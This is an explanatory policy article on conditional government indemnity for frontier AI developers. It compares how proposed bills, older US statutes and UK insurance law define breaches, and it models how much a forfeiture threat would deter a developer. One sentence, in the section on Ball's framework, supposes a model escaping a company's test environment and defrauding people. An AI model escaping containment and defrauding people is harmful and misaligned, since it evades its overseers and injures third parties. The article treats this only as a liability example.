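# Withdrawing government indemnity from AI developers that break safety conditions

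## What a conditional government backstop for AI would be

A government backstop for AI is a state promise to pay the costs of a disaster that AI developers, their insurers and any industry fund will not pay. It concerns very large losses caused by frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), such as losses from an AI-assisted biological attack or the collapse of an electricity grid. The backstop is conditional if a developer must meet certain requirements to get or keep it. The conditions usually proposed are admitting auditors, disclosing known dangers, and following a safety framework, which is the developer's published account of how it tests for and limits severe risks. A developer that breaks a condition may lose its cover or part of the benefit of it, which is called forfeiture.

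As of December 2026, no such indemnity for AI developers exists. Researchers, insurers and think tanks have proposed several since 2024, most of them modelled on the American scheme for nuclear accidents. The proposals cover who would pay in far more detail than what would happen to a developer that broke the terms.

### Liability, insurance and moral hazard

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm done to someone else. Under a negligence rule, the injured person must show that the developer was careless, while under strict liability the developer pays whether or not it was careless. Both rules compensate victims and give the developer a reason to take care, because it has to pay for the harm it causes.

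Insurance passes that bill to someone else in return for a premium. An insurer or a state can also give an indemnity, which is a promise to cover what another party owes to the people it has harmed. A state can also reinsure, which means insuring the insurers. A government that indemnifies a developer deals with it directly and can set its price and terms. If the government reinsures instead, it deals with the insurance company and has to hope that the company passes the pressure on to the developer.

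Anyone who no longer bears the full cost of an accident has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurers have long experience of fighting it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists their tools: leaving the customer to pay part of each loss, charging risky customers more, monitoring them, making cover depend on safety practices, and refusing to pay a claim when the customer has violated the policy. Forfeiture of a state backstop is that last tool in a government's hands. (Cristian Trout, whose papers recur in this literature, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a specialist AI insurer.)

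Liability is also limited in practice by what a company and its insurers can pay. A firm whose damages would exceed that sum is judgment-proof. For example, a developer worth $50 billion with a 1 per cent chance of causing $300 billion of harm creates an expected harm of $3 billion, but because it can lose at most $50 billion, its own expected loss is $500 million. A $1 billion precaution that removed the danger would be worthwhile for society, but it would cost the firm twice what it could expect to save.

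Whether this describes real AI developers depends on the size of the disaster. Trout considered a loss of about $20 billion, which the same article estimates is the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that, since each has assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions, but smaller developers may not be able to. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone, and no company could pay for an AI-enabled pandemic on that scale.

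A state that offers no backstop still faces pressure to pay after a bad enough disaster, because the public expects relief for the victims and sometimes a rescue of the industry. Companies can anticipate this and become less cautious, an effect called charity hazard. Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments cannot credibly promise to withhold disaster relief or to let a critical sector fail, so they already carry the risk without being paid for it. A formal backstop would at least let them charge for it and attach conditions, which is probably the best argument for having one. The same reasoning is a problem for forfeiture, since a government that cannot refuse help in general may find it no easier to refuse after a developer breaches the conditions.

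### How cover is layered

Insurers divide cover for very large risks into layers. The lowest layer pays first, up to a fixed limit, and the next covers losses above that limit. Whoever funds the lowest layer pays in every accident, so designers of these schemes like to assign that layer to the people who can prevent accidents.

The US nuclear scheme, which Congress created in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, is the standard model. According to Trout and colleagues, commercial insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear power industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the third layer. Every operator is charged for the industry's share after an accident, so each has a stake in how carefully the others run their plants. An operator that breaks the safety rules faces penalties, but its victims can still claim compensation.

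Proposals for AI have copied this structure with small changes. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to buy private liability insurance, with an industry pool to cover recurring smaller losses and federal reinsurance for extreme events. The law review article *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also uses Price-Anderson as its template. For the middle layer, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures. Frontier AI companies would put their own money into it, and it would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents.

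The private insurance that would sit beneath a government backstop barely exists yet. Gregory Allen's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Specialist AI policies stop at $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in all. A government that wanted to cover only the losses above private insurance would first have to get someone to provide that insurance.

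### Trout's indemnity programme

Trout's 2024 paper describes the AI Disaster Insurance Program, a scheme that would be mandatory for every developer that trains a model above a set threshold of effective compute (the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms). The developer would pay a fee for each training run, and the state would indemnify it against disasters that no private insurer would cover.

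The fee is supposed to track the risk. A government agency estimates how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, then estimate the probabilities in a regular survey. If the agency valued a disaster at $500 billion and the survey put the chance of a training run causing it at 0.1 per cent, a fee covering the full risk would be $500 million. A developer that persuaded the experts its model was safer would pay less.

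Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout uses a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict everyone else's, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Honesty is then the best strategy for anyone who expects most other respondents to be honest. To make that expectation reasonable, independent experts would heavily outnumber developers in the survey. The agency could also ignore a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee.

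The scheme therefore works almost entirely through price. A developer has to pay the fee and answer the survey. Those who collude over their answers face heavy fines, and a developer that missed the last survey may not train a new frontier model. Trout does not specify what happens to an indemnified developer that hides a dangerous test result or ignores its safety framework. Forfeiture would fit poorly with compulsory participation, because a developer without cover would have to either stop training or carry on with the same unpayable liabilities the programme is meant to address.

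A companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), sets out the liability rules that would accompany the backstop. Developers alone would be strictly liable for catastrophic AI accidents, up to a cap. Trout argues that the cap limits liability less than it seems to, because a firm already can't pay more than it has. The law can raise that limit by setting the cap well above the firm's expected resources and requiring the firm to carry insurance. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

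### The insurers' blueprint and the staged federal backstop

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* appeared in July 2026 with 37 authors, including insurers, academics and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, though only Trout, the corresponding author, takes responsibility for all of it. Most of the report covers everyday losses from AI agents, such as leaked data and mistaken refunds. For catastrophes, it gives a preliminary sketch with four parts: an industry mutual, catastrophe bonds (which pass extreme risks to investors), special liability rules, and a government backstop for losses that exceed the private coverage.

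Trout and colleagues see the backstop as a bargain. In return for committing itself in advance, the state could ask for security measures, transparency and premiums. It could also give insurers summary scores, unavailable elsewhere, from classified tests of how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. Of the main proposals, this one comes closest to a conditional backstop, but it includes no penalty for a developer that takes the cover and then fails to meet its obligations.

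Allen's paper, from September 2026, recommends that Congress prepare a backstop and hold it in reserve. A national database of AI incidents should come first, because without loss data nobody can judge how large the federal layer should be. Private money would cover losses below that layer. Allen prefers the nuclear model to the US terrorism insurance programme, which the July report describes as a straight subsidy that may have encouraged carelessness.

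Much of the recommendation concerns what would trigger the backstop. The statute would have to define in advance which kinds of model failure count, how large the combined losses must be, and which official certifies the event. Allen points to the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017. About $1.4 billion depended on whether an exclusion for acts of war applied, and the parties settled only in January 2024. A forfeiture clause would let lawyers also dispute whether the developer had broken a condition.

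Allen also wants governments to license independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI systems or developers against safety standards. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, sponsored the paper. The paper discusses bills that would fine a developer that deceived its verifier or, in Ohio, deny it a legal protection. But Allen's recommendation for the backstop includes no sanction for a developer that breaks the rules.

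### The American position in late 2026

Politics is the larger obstacle for now. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) ranks a government backstop first among the available structures for its capacity to absorb extreme losses, but last for its near-term political prospects, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments and insurers to build one. Attacks prompted governments to back terrorism insurance. Britain set up its pool in 1993 after the IRA's bombing campaign, and the United States passed its law the year after the attacks of September 2001.

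In the autumn of 2026, senior US officials argued for leaving liability with AI companies, the reverse of an indemnity. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the government would not take on the companies' liability, and that a shield would be "good business for them, bad business for the American people", as Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported a similar message from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. By October, both backed existing liability law over new safety rules, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

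Legal experts whom Eastland consulted doubted that existing law is strong enough for the job, and it is unsettled whether the developer or the user is liable for what an AI agent does. This uncertainty also matters for forfeiture, because an indemnity covers only what a developer owes. Losing it would cost developers little if courts would not make them pay much.

The administration softened its tone in November, when its AI task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months to encourage companies to report serious incidents. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, called this a turnaround. However, the recommendation concerns how agencies enforce their own rules and does not commit the government to compensating victims.

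### An illustrative scheme

Suppose that private insurance and an industry pool pay the first $20 billion of an AI disaster, the state pays the next $100 billion, and the developer pays anything above $120 billion. The $20 billion matches Trout's estimate of the commercial limit, and the $100 billion is a round number. If the developer forfeits its state cover, the insurers and the pool still pay their $20 billion, and the developer owes the rest.

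| Total loss | Insurers and pool pay | State pays if cover stands | Developer owes if cover stands | Developer owes after forfeiture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| $70 billion | $20 billion | $50 billion | nothing | $50 billion |
| $150 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion | $30 billion | $130 billion |

A developer that forfeits its indemnity may owe more than it can pay. If a developer with $30 billion caused a $70 billion disaster, it would lose everything it had, and the victims would still not be fully compensated unless the government covered the rest anyway.

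A threat to withdraw indemnity raises two questions. The first is whether the threat is large enough to change what a developer does, given that bankruptcy already limits how much the developer can lose. The second is whether a government would carry it out while victims were waiting for their money and, quite possibly, its own departments were relying on the developer's models.

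## Which breaches could cost a developer its cover, and what it would lose

Under the scheme above, a developer in breach would lose all of its state cover for a disaster that has already happened, which is the harshest penalty available. A statute could instead end cover only for future events, pause it, reduce it, or remove a legal limit on what the developer owes. Drafters also have to settle how serious the breach must be, whether it must have caused the disaster, whether it must have been deliberate, and who decides.

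No AI indemnity exists, so the wording for one has to come from other texts. The closest are three American bills and a policy paper that propose protecting AI developers from lawsuits. Other sources are older American laws that protect rocket companies, sellers of anti-terrorism equipment and vaccine makers, and a British statute that limits what insurers can do when a customer misleads them.

### What a developer could lose

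Retrospective forfeiture is the penalty in the scheme above, where it leaves the developer owing $50 billion of a $70 billion disaster.

Prospective forfeiture takes effect on a stated date. If the state withdraws cover from 1 April, it still pays its share of a disaster in March. The rule needs careful drafting because months may pass between a developer's mistake and the harm. Suppose a company releases a model in January and loses its cover in April, and a criminal uses the model to attack a water system in June. The state pays if cover depends on the date of release, but not if it depends on the date of injury. A company that published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) cannot recall the copies, so a rule based on the date of injury would leave it without cover for the harm they caused for as long as anyone used them.

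Under a suspension, cover stops while the breach lasts and resumes once the developer fixes it. A developer that turned auditors away on Monday and admitted them on Friday would have no cover for the days between.

A developer could also lose a liability cap like the one in Trout's proposed rules. If the law capped its liability at $120 billion, the developer would owe nothing towards the last $30 billion of a $150 billion disaster. Removing the cap would make it liable for that $30 billion while the state went on paying its $100 billion, so the victims could only gain. But the penalty matters only in disasters that exceed the cap, so it would cost the developer nothing in a $70 billion disaster.

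Finally, the state could reduce its payment. If it paid 60 per cent of its normal $50 billion share of the $70 billion disaster, it would contribute $30 billion and the developer would owe the other $20 billion. A developer with $30 billion could pay that in full, whereas total forfeiture would leave its victims $20 billion short.

### Shields and indemnities

The AI bills would give developers a shield, which blocks lawsuits or makes them harder to win. An indemnity leaves the injured person's claim intact, and the government pays it. The difference matters most when a developer loses its protection.

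In the earlier example, a developer with $30 billion causes a $70 billion disaster. A complete shield would leave the victims with nothing from the developer or its liability insurers, who pay only what their customer owes. If the developer lost the shield, the victims could claim its $30 billion and the $20 billion of insurance and industry money, making them $50 billion better off. Under the indemnity, they start with the full $70 billion, and forfeiture cuts that to the same $50 billion, making them $20 billion worse off.

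Victims' lawyers will look hard for evidence of misconduct if it gives their clients someone to sue. But if the same evidence would cancel the indemnity that pays their clients, they have good reason not to look for it, unless the law guarantees the money from another source. Without that guarantee, the government would have to prove the breach itself, against the victims' interests.

A clause that makes a shield easy to lose therefore helps injured people, but the same clause in an indemnity can harm them. The bills below were not written with this problem in mind, because none of them provides money for victims.

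### What the AI proposals would count as a breach

#### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. Congress had not enacted the bill by 1 December 2025, the start date in its text.

The bill covers errors that an AI product makes while a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional is using it to serve a client. To gain immunity, the developer must publish a model card (a technical document on the model's training data, testing and limitations) and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. It must also tell professionals about known failures. It may black out only trade secrets that have nothing to do with safety, and must justify each redaction in writing.

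A developer that never publishes these documents does not qualify for immunity, whatever caused the harm. A developer that has published them has 30 days to update them after it releases a new version of the product or discovers a serious new way for it to fail. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only where the missing update proximately causes a later harm, meaning that the link is direct enough for the law to hold the developer responsible. A client injured on day 20 could not use the missing update to defeat the immunity, because the deadline would not have passed.

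Developers must also maintain the documents "continuously", and a court would have to reconcile that duty with the 30-day grace period. The immunity does not cover recklessness (consciously ignoring a serious risk) or wilful misconduct.

#### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, Senate Bill 3444, is the only one of the three bills written for catastrophes. It concerns disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of property damage. A frontier model must have contributed to the disaster, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

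A developer would not be liable for such a disaster if it met three conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
- It published a report at release that summarised its risk assessments and what it did about the risks.

The duty to follow the protocol ends at release. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor a model it deploys, but a developer that stopped monitoring a month after release would apparently keep its protection unless a court found it reckless. The bill is much stricter before release, because it doesn't require the breach to have caused the harm. A developer that skipped one promised test could lose its protection even if the test had nothing to do with the disaster.

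A developer that has a similar protocol can also qualify without meeting these conditions, either by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by signing an agreement that gives a federal agency access to its models for testing. Making the agreement secures the shield, and the bill contains no rule removing it from a developer that later breaks the agreement. The lack of such a rule would be a serious gap in a conditional indemnity.

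State senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026, and OpenAI supported it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). In May the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee, the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page. Illinois enacted a different law that summer, SB 315. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that SB 315 requires third-party audits from 2028, leaves enforcement to the state attorney general, and does not let private citizens sue under it.

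#### Ohio HB 628

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would protect developers that submit to a licensed independent verification organisation. If that body has verified a model against a particular risk, and the risk then injures someone, the court presumes that the developer is not liable. The injured person can overturn the presumption by proving that the developer did one of the following:

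- engaged in intentional, wilful or reckless misconduct;
- obtained the verification through material misrepresentations or omissions;
- failed to do what it had told the verifier it would do;
- failed to meet an express condition of the verification;
- failed to disclose newly identified risks, known weaknesses in its safeguards, or other required information;
- failed to make a correction that the verifier had prescribed.

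Apart from the misconduct in the first item, most of these breaches do not have to be deliberate, so an honest oversight could count as one. The injured person must show by clear and convincing evidence both that the breach occurred and that it was a proximate cause of the injury. This is a higher standard of proof than civil courts normally use.

The bill has a separate, much stricter rule for the future. A verifier must revoke its verification if the developer fails to meet its requirements, cooperate with monitoring, follow its own governance policies or make prescribed corrections. This duty applies whether or not the breach was intentional or harmed anyone, although each verifier's plan must include procedures for correcting failures and revoking verification. Revocation does not affect earlier injuries, because the presumption depends on whether the model had a valid verification when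 the injury happened. If the January model in the earlier example lost its verification in April, its developer would have no presumption for an injury in June, whereas in Illinois conduct before January would matter most.

This combination is the best starting point in the three bills for an indemnity. A developer could easily lose protection for future harm, but would find it hard to lose protection for harm that has already happened. People already injured can do nothing about the breach, while a developer whose cover is revoked can still correct the fault or withdraw the model.

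Representative Ty Mathews introduced the bill, and a House committee held three hearings on it in March 2026. Fathom, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Gregory Allen testified in favour, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page. The bill was still in committee at the end of May, and the committee had listed no further hearing by September.

#### Ball's private governance framework

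The Ohio bill resembles the design in Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy paper he wrote while a fellow at Fathom. Government-licensed private bodies would certify developers and audit them every year. In return, developers could not be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing their models. They would remain liable for their own use of the models, for example if a model escaped from a company's test environment and began defrauding people.

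A developer loses the protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence (extreme carelessness). Gross negligence is a lower threshold than recklessness, the threshold in the Illinois bill. The certifier can also revoke protection for non-compliance, so in ordinary cases a private organisation decides whether a developer keeps it. Ball's outline leaves open whether revocation would affect lawsuits over harm that has already happened.

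The most unusual penalty falls on every developer that shares a certifier. If the government finds the certifier negligent, it can revoke the certifier's licence, and all the developers it covered lose protection. Ball gives the example of two companies that both choose the most lenient certifier. If one company's badly supervised model causes a major harm, the other can lose its protection too. This should discourage companies from seeking out lenient certifiers, though Ball admits that it is a blunt penalty. It would be hard to defend in an indemnity, because people injured by one company's model could lose government compensation over another company's breach.

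Ball also suggests that legislators could limit full protection to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million of property damage. For larger incidents, the developer might have only a presumption in its favour, or no protection. A government backstop, by contrast, begins paying only when losses become very large.

### How older American laws define misconduct

#### Space launches

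The federal promise to rocket companies is an actual indemnity, so it is a closer model for an AI backstop than any of the bills. The Federal Aviation Administration decides how much insurance, up to $500 million, a launch company must carry for claims by outsiders. The government pays successful claims above the required amount, up to a further $1.5 billion adjusted for inflation since 1989, according to the U.S. Code's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*. The scheme now applies to licence applications received by 30 September 2028, according to PolicyRisk's *National and Commercial Space Programs*.

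The government may not pay any part of a claim for harm that results from the company's wilful misconduct. This is retrospective forfeiture, and the test is demanding because the company must have acted wilfully and its misconduct must have caused the harm. A company that breaks its licence terms in a lesser way keeps its cover for the accident but faces a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per day of violation.

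The statute and the agency's regulations differ on whose misconduct counts. The statute refers to the licensed company, while the regulations, published in the eCFR as *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, refer to "the party seeking payment". The difference could matter a great deal because the indemnity also covers the company's customers and contractors. If a launch company deliberately ignored a fault and the victims sued its innocent engine supplier, the regulations would let the government pay on the supplier's behalf, but the statute could prevent it. A backstop for AI would need to specify whether a developer's misconduct also removes cover from the cloud providers and other businesses involved in running its model.

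Payment depends on the company giving prompt notice that claims are likely to exceed its insurance, with no exception for an innocent delay. Read literally, this means that late notice could hold up payment, even though careless engineering would not. Congress also has to approve the funds, so even a company that met every condition could not be certain of payment.

Another section of the U.S. Code lets NASA set a lower threshold for refusing cover when it indemnifies users of its space vehicles, excluding claims caused by the user's "actual negligence" as well as by wilful misconduct. Copying that exclusion into an AI backstop could defeat the backstop's purpose under a negligence rule. Victims would have to prove carelessness to win, so the state could refuse to pay most successful claims. The exclusion would make more sense under strict liability.

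#### The SAFETY Act

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 to encourage companies to sell anti-terrorism technology. The government can certify a product after reviewing it, and the seller is then presumed to have a defence against lawsuits over a terrorist attack. Allen's paper for CSIS treats the Act as a precedent for verifying AI.

Under the U.S. Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), a victim can overcome the presumption only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the information the seller submitted during the review. *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (Biagini, 2015) describes official guidance that sets an even narrower test, requiring a "knowing and deliberate intent to deceive the government" during the application.

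The exception does not cover a seller that discovers a dangerous fault after approval and hides it. This limit would work poorly for frontier AI. Ball notes that developers already update their models almost weekly, and many of the most worrying results could arrive after any initial review. An AI indemnity would need a continuing duty to disclose, like the one in the Ohio bill.

The Act also caps a seller's liability at the amount of insurance the government requires it to carry, with no exception for the seller's own misconduct. A legislature that wanted an AI developer to forfeit its cap would have to write its own rule.

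#### The PREP Act

The PREP Act gives makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products almost complete legal immunity after the government declares a health emergency. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The U.S. Code's *Targeted liability protections for pandemic and epidemic products and security countermeasures* defines this as acting intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without legal or factual justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that the harm is highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

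Even then, if drug regulation or public health law covers the manufacturer's conduct, that conduct cannot count as wilful misconduct unless the government has already taken enforcement action. The action must have ended in a penalty or similar remedy, such as a criminal conviction, an injunction, a fine or a product recall. The injured person's lawsuit has to wait for the outcome. When it resumes, the person must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* (2022).

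Involving a regulator first lets specialists judge whether the company broke a technical rule, and spares the company from defending itself before a jury that may know little about its work. But the company also keeps its immunity if the regulator fails to act, whether because it lacks the staff to investigate or because it would rather avoid a fight.

The definition of wilful misconduct is also too narrow for most plausible AI failures. A developer that hid a bad test result to meet a launch date, hoping nobody would misuse the model, might not have acted "to achieve a wrongful purpose" as a court would read that phrase. Recklessness, the term in the American AI bills, describes that behaviour much better.

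### Britain's move away from all-or-nothing forfeiture

British insurers could once impose an extreme form of retrospective forfeiture. If a business failed to disclose something important when it bought a policy, the insurer could cancel the whole policy and refuse every claim. *New Regime of Proportionate Remedies* (2016), by the insurance broker Marsh, notes that this applied even to innocent omissions, and even where the insurer would have charged only slightly more had it known. The *Insurance Act 2015* changed the rule for policies taken out, renewed or varied from 12 August 2016.

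A business must now make a fair presentation of its risks. If it fails to do so, the insurer has a remedy only if it can show that it would otherwise have refused the policy or offered different terms. What it can do then depends on how the business behaved and what the insurer would have done:

| The breach | What the insurer can do |
|---|---|
| Deliberate or reckless | Cancel the policy, refuse all claims and keep the premiums |
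| Neither, but the insurer would have refused cover | Cancel the policy and refuse all claims, but return the premiums |
| Neither, but the insurer would have set different terms | Handle the claim as if the policy had contained those terms |
| Neither, but the insurer would have charged more | Reduce the payment in proportion to the missing premium |

In the last case, the insurer divides the premium it charged by the higher premium it would have charged, and pays that fraction of the claim. In the example from Marsh's *The Insurance Act 2015*, a customer paid £300,000 when the correct price was £400,000, so the insurer pays 75 per cent of the claim.

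The same calculation would work for an AI backstop that charged a risk-based fee. Suppose a developer paid $300 million but would have paid $500 million had it disclosed everything. The state would then pay 60 per cent of its normal share. As in the earlier example of a $70 billion disaster, the state would pay $30 billion and the developer would owe $20 billion, which it could afford.

The British test is whether the breach affected the insurer's decision, not whether it caused the loss. If a factory owner fails to mention a history of fires and the factory then floods, the insurer can still reduce the payment, because it would have charged more for the policy had it known about the fires. In Ohio, the flood victim would have to show that the omission caused the flood. An AI statute could use the British test to correct an unfair price, or the Ohio test to hold a developer responsible for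 the harm its breach caused.

The proportionate method needs a price to start from, so it could not work for a free backstop. In a compulsory scheme like Trout's, the state could not easily argue that it would have refused to cover the developer, though it might show that it would have blocked a particular training run. The method also does not apply to deliberate or reckless breaches, which still lead to total forfeiture. The law firm Kingsley Napley warns in *Out with the old and in with the new* that insurers may struggle to prove that a breach was either.

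The Act also reformed warranties, which are promises a customer makes in a policy, such as to keep a burglar alarm working. Breaking a warranty used to end the insurer's liability from the date of the breach. Now it suspends cover until the customer fixes the breach, if it can be fixed. Customers who break a term meant to reduce a particular kind of risk can still claim if they show that the breach could not have made the actual loss more likely. For example, a broken burglar alarm would not normally defeat a claim for flood damage.

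### Matching the penalty to the breach

Taken together, these laws suggest different tests for each penalty. Retrospective forfeiture needs the strictest test, because it can take money from people who have already been hurt. Prospective forfeiture and suspension can be easier to trigger, since the developer can avoid further loss by complying or by withdrawing its model. Losing a cap can also have a somewhat looser test than losing the indemnity, because it gives victims a larger claim and leaves the state's payment in place. A workable scheme might look like this:

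| Penalty | Must the breach have caused the loss? | How serious must it be? | State of mind | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective forfeiture | Yes | Serious | Deliberate or reckless | A court |
| Prospective forfeiture | No | Serious or repeated | Any | The regulator, with a right of appeal |
| Suspension | No | Any safety breach left uncorrected after a warning | Any | The regulator or verifier, with quick review |
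| Loss of a liability cap | Yes | Serious | Grossly negligent or worse | A court |
| Reduced cover | No, but it must have lowered the fee | Enough to change the fee | Any | The agency that sets the fee, with a right of appeal |

Three examples show how much depends on these choices. In each, the disaster is an attack with a biological weapon that an AI model helped to build.

A developer refuses an audit in March, and the attack happens in June. The refusal may be deliberate and serious, but it is hard to show that it caused the attack, because nobody knows what the auditors would have found. The space-launch exclusion would probably leave the developer's cover intact. The SAFETY Act probably would too, because the refusal came after the application. In Ohio, the verifier would have to revoke its verification, and the developer would lose the presumption for later injuries.

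Suspension is the natural penalty here, but if cover is suspended when an attack happens, the state pays nothing for that attack, just as it would after retrospective forfeiture. A warning and a short deadline, like the 30 days in the RISE Act, would make this less likely. The state would also have to decide whether the developer could keep running its models without cover after the deadline.

**A concealed test result.** Before release, a developer's own tests show that its model gives practical help in making a dangerous pathogen. The developer hides the result, and the attackers use that ability. This is the clearest case for retrospective forfeiture, because the breach was deliberate, serious and closely connected to the harm. The developer would probably lose the Ohio presumption. It might also lose the Illinois shield, because it had to publish a summary of its test results and a court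 could well find it reckless. A British insurer could refuse the entire claim. Under a rule like the PREP Act's, though, the developer would keep its immunity until a regulator had acted against it.

The results change if the hidden danger is unrelated to the disaster. Suppose the developer had concealed a weakness in the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and the biological attack did not involve it. The causal tests in Ohio and the space-launch scheme would now protect the developer. The British insurer could still refuse to pay, because it would have set different terms had it known. For an AI backstop, total forfeiture would be hard to justify here, but the state would have a good case for recovering the fee it should have received or for ending future cover.

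If a developer reported a leak of customer data ten days late and an unrelated biological attack followed, losing $50 billion of cover over the late report would be absurd. An ordinary fine would fit the breach far better. Most of these laws avoid that outcome. The RISE Act and the Ohio presumption both require a causal link, and the Illinois conditions mostly concern the period before release. The strict rules are the exceptions. An Ohio verifier might have to revoke a developer's verification even for a small lapse if timely reporting was one of the requirements.

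Suppose instead that the report had concerned the attack itself. The developer had caught someone trying to obtain instructions for the same pathogen but waited ten extra days to tell the authorities. They might have used those days to stop the attack, so a court could reasonably treat the late report as one of its causes.

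## When the threat would deter, and why a state might not carry it out

A forfeiture clause changes what a developer does only if breaking the rules would cost the developer more than it gains. Retrospective forfeiture imposes that cost only if a disaster happens, somebody proves the breach, and the government carries out the penalty, and none of these is certain.

### What the threat is worth

Take a developer worth $60 billion that has promised to run a safety test before it releases a model and is thinking of skipping it. Assume that the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average outcomes and treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 as equal to losing $1. The threat will deter it only if:

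*chance of a disaster × chance of proving the breach × chance that the state acts × the developer's loss > gain from the breach*

Suppose the chance of a disaster is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of proving the breach is 50 per cent, and the chance that the state acts is 20 per cent. A 0.1 per cent annual chance of losing $60 billion is an expected loss of $60 million a year. The difficulty of proof halves that, so if the state were certain to act, the threat of losing the entire company would cost the developer $30 million a year in expectation. With a 20 per cent chance that the state acts, it costs only $6 million.

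These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the first one. But a breach could plausibly be worth more than $30 million to the developer. If the test would delay the release by a week and the model would earn $5 million in profit a day, skipping the test would gain the developer $35 million. Assuming the model stays in use for a year, the developer would skip the test even if enforcement were certain. If the chance of enforcement were 20 per cent, the developer would run the test only if the chance of a disaster were at least about 0.6 per cent a year.

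The formula uses the chance of a disaster after the breach, so the threat is larger for more dangerous breaches. A breach that doubled that chance to 0.2 per cent would also double the expected penalty, to $12 million. However, the threat's effect depends on how likely the developer thinks a disaster is. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many venture-backed startups. A founder who thought the chance was 0.01 per cent would put the expected penalty at $600,000.

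### How bankruptcy limits the threat

Because a company cannot lose more than it is worth, forfeiture adds less to its losses in some disasters than in others. Under the illustrative scheme, in which the state's $100 billion layer starts at $20 billion, a developer worth $60 billion would face these losses:

| Total loss | Developer loses if cover stands | Developer loses after forfeiture | Difference |
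|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | nothing | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| $100 billion | nothing | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| $150 billion | $30 billion | $60 billion | $30 billion |
| $180 billion or more | $60 billion | $60 billion | nothing |

The threat is therefore strongest in a disaster of around $100 billion, the case calculated above. Once losses reach $180 billion, the developer is bankrupt with or without its cover, so the threat of forfeiting it adds no deterrent. This is a weakness in a scheme that exists because of the worst disasters.

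A liability cap would partly fix this. If the law capped the developer's liability at $120 billion, a compliant developer would survive a disaster of any size, because the insurers, the pool and the state would pay everything up to the cap. The cap would protect the company, but it would also give it the full $60 billion to lose by breaking the rules.

There is good evidence from other industries that companies respond to these limits. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong signs of the judgment-proof problem, and evidence that compulsory insurance can reduce the harm. Limited assets can also encourage care, since victims would otherwise take the money spent on precautions if the company went bankrupt. But that effect is small when an accident is very unlikely.

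The owners of a bankrupt company also lose its future profits, which may matter more than its current assets. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which companies want to survive. If a damages bill is the most likely cause of failure, a company may take even more care than one that could pay the damages in full. If poor business is the most likely cause, the company takes less care than its limited assets alone would lead it to take, because spending on safety makes failure more likely. A developer that is losing money in a race with its rivals probably worries more about its next funding round than about a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster.

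### Losing cover for the future

Prospective forfeiture takes away cover for later events, but it also ends the developer's payments for that cover. The state pays $80 billion of a $100 billion disaster, so if the chance of one is 0.1 per cent a year, a fair fee is $80 million a year. A very large, risk-neutral developer that lost this cover would be no worse off, because the fees it saved would equal the expected loss it took on.

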